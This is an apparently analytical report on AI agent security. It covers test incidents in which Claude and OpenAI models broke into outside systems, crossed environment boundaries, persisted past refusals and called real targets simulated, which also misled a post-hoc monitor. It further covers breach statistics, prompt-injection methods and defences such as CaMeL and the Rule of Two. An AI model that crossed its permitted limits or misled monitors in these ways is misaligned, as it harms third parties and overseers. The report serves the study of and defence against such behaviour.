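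In a review that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. To test the effect of such flaws, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did so. Training on such environments can therefore produce this behaviour, but the experiment does not establish that it caused the real incidents.

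Anthropic is more confident about a decision it made before releasing Mythos 5. It had a few training exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises, and a second version without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

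The company now calls dropping the exercises "a mistake". In a later experiment, it took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of alignment exercises. The copy scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, against 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence that a developer can partly direct a model, but may give up some of that ability to make a product more convenient, without knowing at the time what the consequences will be.

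Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. In September Anthropic added such cases to its regular tests, and it engaged METR to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

### Rebuilding the incidents

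Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. In one, the model was given a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which it took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. A second group of scenarios gave the model ordinary software, data and machine-learning tasks that it could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its environment. The table shows how often each model did so.

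| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80% of runs, far more often than the models before and after it. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in 21% and 22% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The drop after Mythos 5 therefore only returned the rate to roughly its earlier level or slightly above it. The technical tasks are more encouraging, because the rates there have mostly fallen with newer models.

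These percentages don't estimate how often the models would do harm in real use. An automated auditor adapted each scenario to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The surroundings were also fake, and in every harmful run of the hacking exercise the model had written that the situation was fake in some way, possibly with good reason. A model that attacks what it correctly identifies as a mock-up harms nobody, but Mythos 5 also wrote that its situation was fake when its target was real.

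### The case for blaming the tests

Many security specialists blame the incidents mainly on careless testing. Sanjay Beri, chief executive of the security company Netskope, asked of OpenAI's model, "How can that thing not be put in a proper sandbox?", quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's AI agents compromised a customer at second tech firm Modal*. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that might do damage. Anthropic agrees its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

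The tests were also unusual. Testers told the models to attack something, sometimes gave them no way to succeed, and let them work for many hours without human intervention. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK institute had switched off some cybersecurity safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there. The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the form the institute tested.

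OpenAI provides the strongest figure on this side. After the Hugging Face incident, it created a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same set of hacking problems. This tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Neither changes the model's weights, so the developer gained a great deal of control without retraining.

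A hundredfold reduction can still leave a noticeable risk. If a model compromised infrastructure in, hypothetically, 20% of its attempts at an impossible problem, the production set-up would bring that down to 0.2%, or 20 in every 10,000 attempts. The words "can drop" also allow for smaller reductions. The hundredfold figure is for ChatGPT's own set-up. The email assistant's vendor rents a model but writes its own system prompt and software, so it can't count on the same improvement.

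Anthropic tested its production safeguards on records of its first three incidents. Its classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. The safeguard that reviews an agent's actions in Claude Code would have stopped two, but it blocked only 7% of the actions in the third. Another monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claims to be in a simulation. It flagged about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% without it, so a check that relies on a model's own explanation can repeat the model's mistake.

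### The case for blaming the models

A bad sandbox explains how a model reached another organisation's system, but not why it attacked that system. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. Mythos 5 continued in replays where it acknowledged that its target might be real. In the UK case, the agents were deliberately given internet access and nobody had told them they were offline, yet they took harmful action in 10 of 122 runs.

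The Australian case is even harder to attribute to a hacking test, because the agent's task was to research medical spending. It met repeated refusals and, in Albanese's account, did not accept them. A human researcher who could not obtain a statistic would normally ask for it or leave it out. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* reports that Asymmetric Security, a company that analysed the agents' activity, found that they adapted their behaviour when they ran into restrictions.

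Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says that production safeguards would add protection if it did arise. That is plausible for the most extreme conduct, such as publishing malicious software, but less convincing for crossing boundaries in general. In Anthropic's own tests of ordinary technical work, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross a boundary in 70% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%. Anthropic concluded from these tests that the behaviour is not unique to cybersecurity.

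Ordinary work can create similar conditions, since impossible tasks are common in offices. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to find a signed contract that the other side never sent. The assistant should report that it can't find one, but if it persists, it might search a colleague's mailbox or try a password it came across in an old message. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear authorisation occur in deployed products.

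On balance, the evidence points to faults in the models. The test conditions made those faults much more likely to appear and much more harmful. Better isolation would have prevented most of these breaches, and the production safeguards would probably have prevented many of them. But both developers eventually changed their training as well as their test environments, and the training changes would have been unnecessary if the models had only followed reasonable instructions in a badly built exercise.

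### A breach caused by somebody else's agent

The production safeguards protect outsiders only when the person running the agent uses them. In October 2026 an agent entered an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides software for developers. The agent belonged to an outside researcher evaluating ARTEX, a tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks for authorised security testing. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), WorkOS said the agent had escaped its isolated environment and the researcher had not intended any contact with the company.

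The agent took business contacts, account histories and summaries of conversations with customers. According to menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*, the first confirmed access was on 25 October, but WorkOS noticed only on 30 October, when the agent retrieved data in bulk. The researcher later said they had deleted the data without sharing it. An independent forensic company matched the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence that the agent was the researcher's. But nobody has published how the agent left its test environment, so it's unclear whether the model, the tool or the researcher's set-up was mainly at fault.

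WorkOS acknowledged that it had left the application open to the internet, protected it weakly and been slow to detect the intrusion. It has since closed its internal tools to the internet, replaced the credentials involved and started using ARTEX to test its systems. A human intruder could have exploited the same weaknesses. WorkOS had not deployed the agent or given it any permissions, so limits on its own AI products would not have prevented the breach.

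## What breach statistics and surveys show

The WorkOS intrusion is hard to classify because it involved both an escaped AI agent and a weakly protected application. Nobody has published the share of all breaches caused by models behaving in unintended ways. Most of the AI breach figures that people often quote as this share concern attackers who used AI, AI products with ordinary security flaws, or employees who put company data into a chatbot.

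### Two annual reports

In July, IBM (2026) released its latest *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. It conducted 3,558 interviews, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses case records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025.

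The two reports differ on how attackers usually get in. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) lists phishing as the most common way in, and attributes 55% of the breaches in its sample to malicious attacks, 23% to human error and 22% to IT failures. Excluding employees' mistakes and misuse, Verizon puts software flaws first at 31%, ahead of phishing at 16% and stolen passwords at 13%. Part of the difference may arise because Verizon gathered records in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which can use one software flaw against many organisations.

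Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. By that definition the Replit deletion was an incident but not a breach. The same is true of most of the real harm in ROGUE-AI's catalogue.

Neither report has a category for a model's own behaviour. Verizon sorts breaches into seven kinds of action, such as hacking, malware and error, and attributes the breaches to outsiders, insiders or business partners. If the email assistant sent a contract to the wrong client, an investigator would probably record a "misdelivery", the same label used when a clerk puts a letter in the wrong envelope. In IBM's scheme it could be a human error or an IT failure. The totals may already include breaches of this kind, but nobody can identify them.

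Both reports also mainly cover 2025. They end before the model intrusions of mid-2026 and most of the agent accidents in ROGUE-AI's catalogue. The table sorts IBM's main figures on AI into four kinds of event.

| What happened | IBM's figure | Did a model's unintended behaviour cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker used AI | 1 in 4 malicious breaches | Usually not |
| An attacker used an ordinary flaw in an AI product | Part of the 21% of organisations that reported a breach targeting AI | No |
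| An AI product's model behaved in an unintended way | Another part of that 21%, plus accidents that IBM does not count separately | Yes |
| Staff used AI tools their employer had not approved | 43% of organisations | Usually not |

### Attackers who used AI

The most widely quoted of these figures is that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than a year earlier. ComplexDiscovery reports that deepfakes and other impersonation made up 45% of these attacks, AI-enabled malware 19% and AI-written phishing 17%. Malicious attacks caused 55% of all breaches in the sample, so attackers used AI in about 14% of the total.

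IBM's figure for attackers' use of AI does not measure lack of control. When a criminal clones a finance director's voice, the tool does what the criminal wants, and the victim may not use any AI at all. Some attackers persuade a commercial model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, which is a failure of control, but the figure also includes attackers whose tools have no restrictions. It also depends on victims working out what the attacker used, and another 11% could not tell whether AI was involved.

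IBM nevertheless quoted the figure in an article about models that had entered outside systems during tests, so a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of such events. Hackread claimed in the headline of *Verizon DBIR* (2026) that AI helped hackers in 31% of recent breaches, but Verizon's 31% is the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI to find or exploit it.

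Verizon examined attackers' use of AI separately, using data from Anthropic on 793 users whom the company had penalised for malicious hacking. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, nearly all well known to defenders. Phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but its share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. The data end in February 2026, and Verizon warned that this conclusion might soon be out of date.

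### AI products with ordinary flaws

In IBM's study, 21% of organisations reported a breach targeting an AI model or application, up from 13% the year before. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the figure as 21% of all breaches, which may not be the same because an organisation can have more than one breach. The most common causes were compromised connections to other software, such as plug-ins (27%), and badly configured cloud services (27%).

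IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the organisation's systems, not from flaws in a particular model. The causes of the breaches support this. IBM also argues from the fact that organisations reported similar incident rates whether they used open-source models or a supplier's, but this is weaker evidence. Language models of both kinds read instructions and data as one text, and if that shared weakness caused many breaches, the rates would also be similar.

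IBM also found that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls on their AI. But only 40% of all the organisations in the study had such controls, so lacking them was common even where nobody had attacked the AI. Restricting who can use an email assistant also doesn't stop it from following instructions in a stranger's email.

A breach of an AI system may have little to do with the model, as a 2026 case shows. Lilli is an internal AI platform that more than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use for research and document analysis. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes how Codewall, a security company, set an AI agent to attack it. The agent gained full access to the live database through SQL injection, an attack that parameterised queries prevent. McKinsey's programmers had parameterised the values that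 users sent, but not every part of the request.

The database contained 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. McKinsey learned of the flaw on 1 March and fixed it within a day. An outside forensic firm found no evidence that Codewall or anyone else unauthorised had accessed client data. Codewall sells automated attack testing, and the security analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks its account blurs the difference between being able to reach data and taking it. The case also counts partly as an AI-assisted attack, since the intruder was an AI agent.

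Nothing in the case suggests that Lilli's model misbehaved, and a better-controlled model could have made the consequences worse. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, which an intruder could have rewritten without leaving the usual traces. A model that followed its system prompt perfectly would then have followed the intruder's version.

The other case came to light in November. Researchers at the security company Dragos had sent about two million prompts to AI services since July, each carrying a unique web link or password as bait. Anyone who used one must have read the prompt that contained it. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three companies that host AI models, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the companies knew until the researchers told them.

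In the largest theft, the attackers copied every baited request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the hosting company had rejected before any model processed them, so the attackers must have been copying the traffic as it arrived. They almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to such hosts, dropped all three companies. Training could not have protected these prompts, because the theft did not depend on anything a model did.

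### Breaches through the model's behaviour

IBM's study includes attacks that work through the model, such as prompt injection and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. IBM's researchers say these "behavioral attacks undermine how AI models reason and respond" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). IBM has publicised the average cost of these attacks, but not how often they happened.

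The published figures still give a rough upper limit on how common successful prompt injection was. The most common causes each accounted for 27% of the breaches targeting AI, so prompt injection accounted for at most 27%, assuming IBM ranked it on the same list. Since 21% of the organisations reported such a breach, at most about 6% of the sample (0.27 × 0.21), or about 34 of the 602 organisations, knew they had suffered a successful prompt injection.

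The limit does not cover unnoticed injections, accidents without an attacker, or other attacks on models. A compromised plug-in can also do damage by misleading the model, as malicious components did in ROGUE-AI's rebuilds, but IBM would presumably still count it among the ordinary causes. The true share of breaches that involve a model's behaviour could therefore be above 6% or far below it.

### Staff who put data into AI tools

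"Shadow AI" is staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. In IBM's study, 43% of organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. About half of these incidents led to lost or compromised data, according to ComplexDiscovery.

In most such cases the employee, not the model, behaves unexpectedly. For example, an analyst might paste customer records into a personal chatbot account, and the chatbot summarises them as asked. The employer has lost control of the records because it does not know where they are or who can read them. Verizon found that source code was the type of data employees most often sent to outside AI tools against company policy.

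The risk then depends on what the tool's supplier does with the data. Dragos found that one Chinese AI lab opened the planted links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked with a setting against data collection or storage.

Some of the 43% may still involve a model's behaviour. IBM found that 42% of shadow AI incidents disrupted operations, which pasting text into a chatbot would rarely do. The category depends on whether a tool was approved, whatever the tool did, so if an employee installed an agent such as OpenClaw without permission and it deleted the office's mail, IBM's respondents could reasonably report that as shadow AI.

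Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. In the full report, however, 45% is the share of employees who use any AI tool, approved or not, on a work device at least once every 15 days. A closer measure of unapproved use is the share of users who reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, which was 67%, slightly lower than the year before.

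### Surveys about agents and permissions

Some surveys ask companies whether their AI agents have ever exceeded their permissions, which seems to measure lack of control more directly than breach reports do. The results depend heavily on the wording of the question. If ordinary code enforces an agent's permissions, the agent can exceed them only by finding a flaw or using someone else's credentials. Much more often, an agent does something its permissions allowed but its owner did not want. A manager may answer "yes" in both cases, so the results can count a badly chosen setting together with an intrusion.

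Asking whether a company has ever had a "rogue" agent also doesn't measure how often agents overstep. A headline that most companies have had one is compatible with error rates that differ a hundredfold. Suppose each company in a survey has given its agents 10,000 tasks, and agents overstep in one task in 10,000. If the errors are independent, about 63% of the companies will have seen at least one. The share would also be about 63% if each company had assigned only 100 tasks and agents overstepped in one task in 100.

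Survey answers also depend on how closely a company monitors its agents. A company that records everything its agents do will find more unwanted actions than one that records nothing, so the more careful company may look worse. In IBM's study, only 29% of organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI. A security manager at one of the others could sincerely report that no agent had misbehaved, even if some had.

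Many surveys also come from companies that sell a remedy. IBM, for example, sponsored and analysed its own study, and the findings favour the kinds of identity, encryption and automation products it sells. As ComplexDiscovery notes, this does not make the data wrong, but a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. A survey by a company that sells controls for agents deserves more trust if the company publishes the exact question, the number of agents each respondent runs, and a count of events that caused actual harm.

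### Why there is no rate per use

Airlines can report accidents per flight because they know both numbers. Nobody outside the companies that run AI agents knows how many harmful events there have been, or how many tasks agents carried out with enough access to do harm. Verizon's 45% counts employees rather than agent tasks, and most of those employees may only be asking a chatbot questions.

ROGUE-AI's catalogue lists 72 cases of real harm, but no published source gives a reliable figure for how many tasks agents completed in the period it covers, or for what share of harmful events became public. To illustrate with invented numbers, if agents had completed a billion tasks, the 72 cases would give a rate of about 7 in 100 million. If only one harmful event in a thousand became public, the real rate would be about 7 in 100,000.

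Many breaches go uncounted because the victims do not know about them, as the three hosting companies did not, or because they stay silent. Verizon says a "culture of secrecy" often keeps it from getting details even about cases it knows of. News coverage biases the count in the opposite direction, because a deletion by an AI agent makes news when the same deletion by a clerk would not.

The biases are unlikely to cancel out. Suppose that models' behaviour causes 2 in every 100 breaches. If all of those become public but only a tenth of the others do, models would appear to cause 17% of breaches. If victims instead discover a tenth of the breaches caused by models and half of the others, the figure would be 0.4%. Doubling Verizon's sample of 22,000 cases would not fix this, because it could still miss the same kinds of event.

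Developers and large vendors could publish better statistics, since they hold records of what their agents did. For each set of permissions, they could report how many tasks agents performed and how many harmful actions they took. Dragos's method could help with events that would otherwise go unnoticed. A company could put unique false passwords in the documents its assistant reads and watch for anyone using them, though it would still have to find out whether the model or an ordinary flaw had leaked them.

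### Frequency and cost

Among the breaches that organisations knew about, most of them from 2025, ordinary causes such as unpatched software, phishing and stolen passwords were far more common than prompt injection. A company that spent its whole security budget on its AI models would have left these more common causes unaddressed. The figures do not show whether unintended model behaviour causes 5% of breaches or 0.05%, or how that share has changed as agents have gained more permissions during 2026.

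IBM's cost figures appear to show that failures of the model are especially expensive. The average breach cost $4.99 million. Incidents involving AI averaged $5.33 million and others $4.70 million, according to Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. ComplexDiscovery gives the averages for particular types of attack on AI:

| Type of incident | Average cost |
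|---|---|
| Model inversion | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million |
| Malicious model | $4.94 million |
| Model evasion | $4.72 million |
| Compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins | $4.37 million |

The two most expensive types of breach work through the model's behaviour, which fits the idea that such breaches do more damage. But evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that the model misjudges, does too, and it cost less than the average breach. The prompt injection figure is based on at most about 34 organisations, so one or two very expensive cases could have changed it considerably. Ponemon did not choose the organisations at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and it extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records.

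Even a reliable difference would not prove that the model's behaviour caused the extra cost. Organisations that can recognise a prompt injection may be larger than average, with more data to lose and more customers to notify. The averages are also a poor guide to what a small office with an email assistant would lose.

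## What changes when the model's permissions are limited

Developers cannot use breach statistics to separate the model's part in a breach from that of its surroundings, but they can test this by experiment. They can leave the model unchanged, alter only what the surrounding software lets it do, and count the breaches again. If the breaches stop while the model remains as unpredictable as before, lack of control over the model is not enough by itself to cause them.

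Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, came close to running this experiment. They put three secret codes into the system prompt of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second model tried to extract them, revising its messages over as many as 500 rounds of ten attacks each. Five of the defences tested relied at least partly on a model's judgement, such as a rule against revealing secrets or a ranking of instructions. All five broke, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. Another defence, ordinary code that withheld any reply containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

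That zero somewhat overstates how well the filter works. The researchers detected leaks by searching replies for exact text, which is almost what the filter does, so both could have missed a secret in altered form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. Still, the model was as easy to trick with the filter as without it, and only the outcome changed. An even simpler remedy would have been to keep the codes out of the prompt, since a model can't reveal something it has never received.

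### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out. The attacker hides instructions in the text to send them the private data. If any of the three conditions is missing, the theft fails even if the model is fooled.

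A single tool can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public comments that anyone can write, open private projects and publish changes. Vendors fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the way data could get out. But users who connect tools from several suppliers can create the combination themselves, and then no vendor can fix it. Ways for data to get out are also easy to overlook, because even loading an image from a website can send data to whoever runs the site.

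Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or subject to another reliable check. Because the rule includes changes as well as communication, it also covers attacks that delete files or make payments.

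The table applies the rule to the office's email assistant, assuming that an attacker's email has fooled the model whenever it reaches it.

| What the vendor removes | What the attacker can still achieve | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Private mail goes to a stranger | Nothing |
| Strangers' text: the assistant reads only approved senders | Nothing, unless the attacker takes over an approved account or a colleague forwards the email | Help with mail from new customers |
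| Private data: the assistant sees one new message at a time | Spam or false promises in the office's name | Replies that draw on earlier mail |
| Sending and deleting: the assistant only writes drafts and summaries | A misleading draft, or a summary that omits a deadline | Automatic replies and clean-ups |

In the expected-loss formula, blocking strangers' text reduces the occasions for harm, withholding private data reduces the loss per event, and blocking sending makes it more likely that something outside the model stops a bad action. None of these changes makes the model less likely to obey a hostile sentence. If the assistant obeys a hostile email once every five months, it will do so just as often after it loses the power to send, but it will leave a strange draft in a folder instead of sending a contract to a stranger.

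An agent can switch to a different pair of properties during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could first search the web without access to private data, then open internal systems after the software has cut off its outside communication. The software has to cut off communication first because hostile text from the web may still be in the agent's context when it reaches the private files.

Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An assistant that reads only colleagues' mail and is allowed to delete it has two of the properties. It could still lose an instruction and empty the inbox, as Summer Yue's assistant did. Preventing that takes other limits, such as a cap on deletions per hour or a mail server that keeps deleted messages for a month.

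### How CaMeL works

Removing any one of the three properties makes an email assistant less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a design that lets an agent keep all three but controls how data moves between them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

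1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. When it fetches the email, it labels the text as coming from an untrusted source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The software accepts only an address, and gives it the same label as the email.
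4. Before sending, the software checks a rule that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the address is not one of them, it can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The order may fool the second model, but that model has no tools for forwarding email. The order never reaches the planning model, whose program has no forwarding step. CaMeL protects an agent in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database, by fixing the structure of the task before the untrusted text arrives.

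The attacker can still trick the second model into returning the wrong address. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but without labels, so his design could have sent a private document to that address. CaMeL's labels prevent this by travelling with each piece of data and determining what the software may do with it, which makes them related to Hardy's capabilities.

CaMeL's first results were on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and office work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so it cost more to run.

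### The cost in completed tasks

Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. With the rules on data switched off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the rules on, it completed 37.5% with both, because the rules made many legitimate tasks impossible.

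The rules stopped very few additional attacks in this test because the separate plan had already defeated nearly all of them. Attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the rules and in none of 588 with them. But the test used a fixed list of attacks. An attacker who knew the design would try to corrupt the data instead of the plan, and only the rules protect against that. A vendor that skipped the rules to keep the system more useful would leave it open to such attacks.

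CaMeL's good score on AgentDojo also depended on the kind of task. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, whereas all 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) do. For example, a shopping agent might reach the checkout and find an instruction on the web page to log in first. The instruction is helpful, but nobody could have included it in the plan. The table gives results with GPT-4o.

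| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting: marks outside text as data | 55% | 28% |
| Progent: checks each tool call against rules | 7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT: starts from a plan but can revise it | 30% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL let no attacks through, but it also completed no tasks, so its security was of no practical use here. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for a fixed plan, so most offices would see a result between this one and AgentDojo's. A version of the open model Llama with extra training against injections completed 55% of the tasks and let 9% of attacks through. On this benchmark, changing the model's weights preserved far more usefulness than restricting its actions did, but it stopped fewer attacks than CaMeL, DRIFT or Progent.

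Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model. It reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 45% to 27%. They then wrote an attack on the part of Progent where a language model helps to set the rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, because attackers often beat earlier defences by adapting to them. However, the new attack may have been weak, and nobody tried one that used only actions Progent already allowed. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind.

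### Designs that recover some of the usefulness

Garby and colleagues designed an agent, Randori, to reduce this loss. Its planning model can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted, such as a bill that the user has asked it to pay. It has to do so before any untrusted text arrives, so such text cannot influence the decision. Randori also runs its program in an artificial environment before running it on the real account. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its rules on.

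Attackers succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs against Randori, both in the same case. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels on data cannot solve this, because the user did want the agent to follow the file. Removing the option to trust outside data stopped the attack, but it also made ordinary requests to pay a bill fail.

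Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write out the whole task in advance, with a branch for each situation it could foresee. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept 28% of a leading model's performance with one attempt at each task, and up to 57% with five attempts, assuming somebody can tell which attempt worked.

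An attacker could not add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website, because the plan already included dismissing such notices. Foerster and colleagues tried using other models and the page's underlying code to cross-check the screen, but neither check reliably prevented this.

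CaMeL is also not designed to prevent misleading text, so an attacker could still make an assistant leave a contract deadline out of a summary. Information can also leak without anyone copying it. If an agent sends a message only when an account balance is high, the message reveals that the balance is high even if it contains no figures. CaMeL blocks the simplest leaks of this kind, but Garby and colleagues found others that its tracking missed. They wrote machine-checked proofs that the software running Randori has no such gaps in its tracking, apart from what an observer could learn from a run that never finishes. The proofs depend on a programmer labelling every data source correctly.

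### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

In the NCSC's advice on limiting what a model can do, David C tells engineers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. He favours limits that don't rely on a language model. He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This principle came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

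A stranger can send the office a message but cannot search its files or delete its mail. Under this principle, the assistant could not search files or delete mail either while the stranger's email was in its context. It could still summarise the email, but a user who wanted to reply with figures from an old contract would have to start a new session without the stranger's text. This restriction is less convenient, but a programmer can enforce it with ordinary code.

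David C also suggests recording failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect a message and the failures may reveal them. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword those phrases endlessly.

His advice that some uses may not suit language models has practical consequences. Suppose an office wants an agent to read invoices from unknown suppliers and pay them from the company account, with nobody checking. The job requires untrusted text, access to a sensitive system and the power to act, so the vendor can't remove any of these without abandoning the job. The vendor could cap the payments or require a purchase order that matches each invoice, but then a conventional program would decide which payments go through. If the company can't accept either limit, or the losses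 that could still occur, a language model is the wrong tool.

### Whether people read what they approve

Both Meta's rule and CaMeL fall back on asking the user when an action is risky. This worked perfectly with ROGUE-AI's simulated user, but real people do much worse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project with the agent, and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

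Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise human failure. The testers were also working on a practice project and may have been more careless than with their own files. But if the result is even roughly right, approval is a weak safeguard. In the first example of expected loss, if the outside check stopped 13.6% of the assistant's bad actions instead of half, there would be about 0.17 breaches a month instead of 0.1.

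The problem also affects people who aren't programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

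The group that set standing rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Even in the group that reviewed every action, roughly 40% of the excessive ones went ahead.

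The problem lies partly in the requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could not have made an informed decision.

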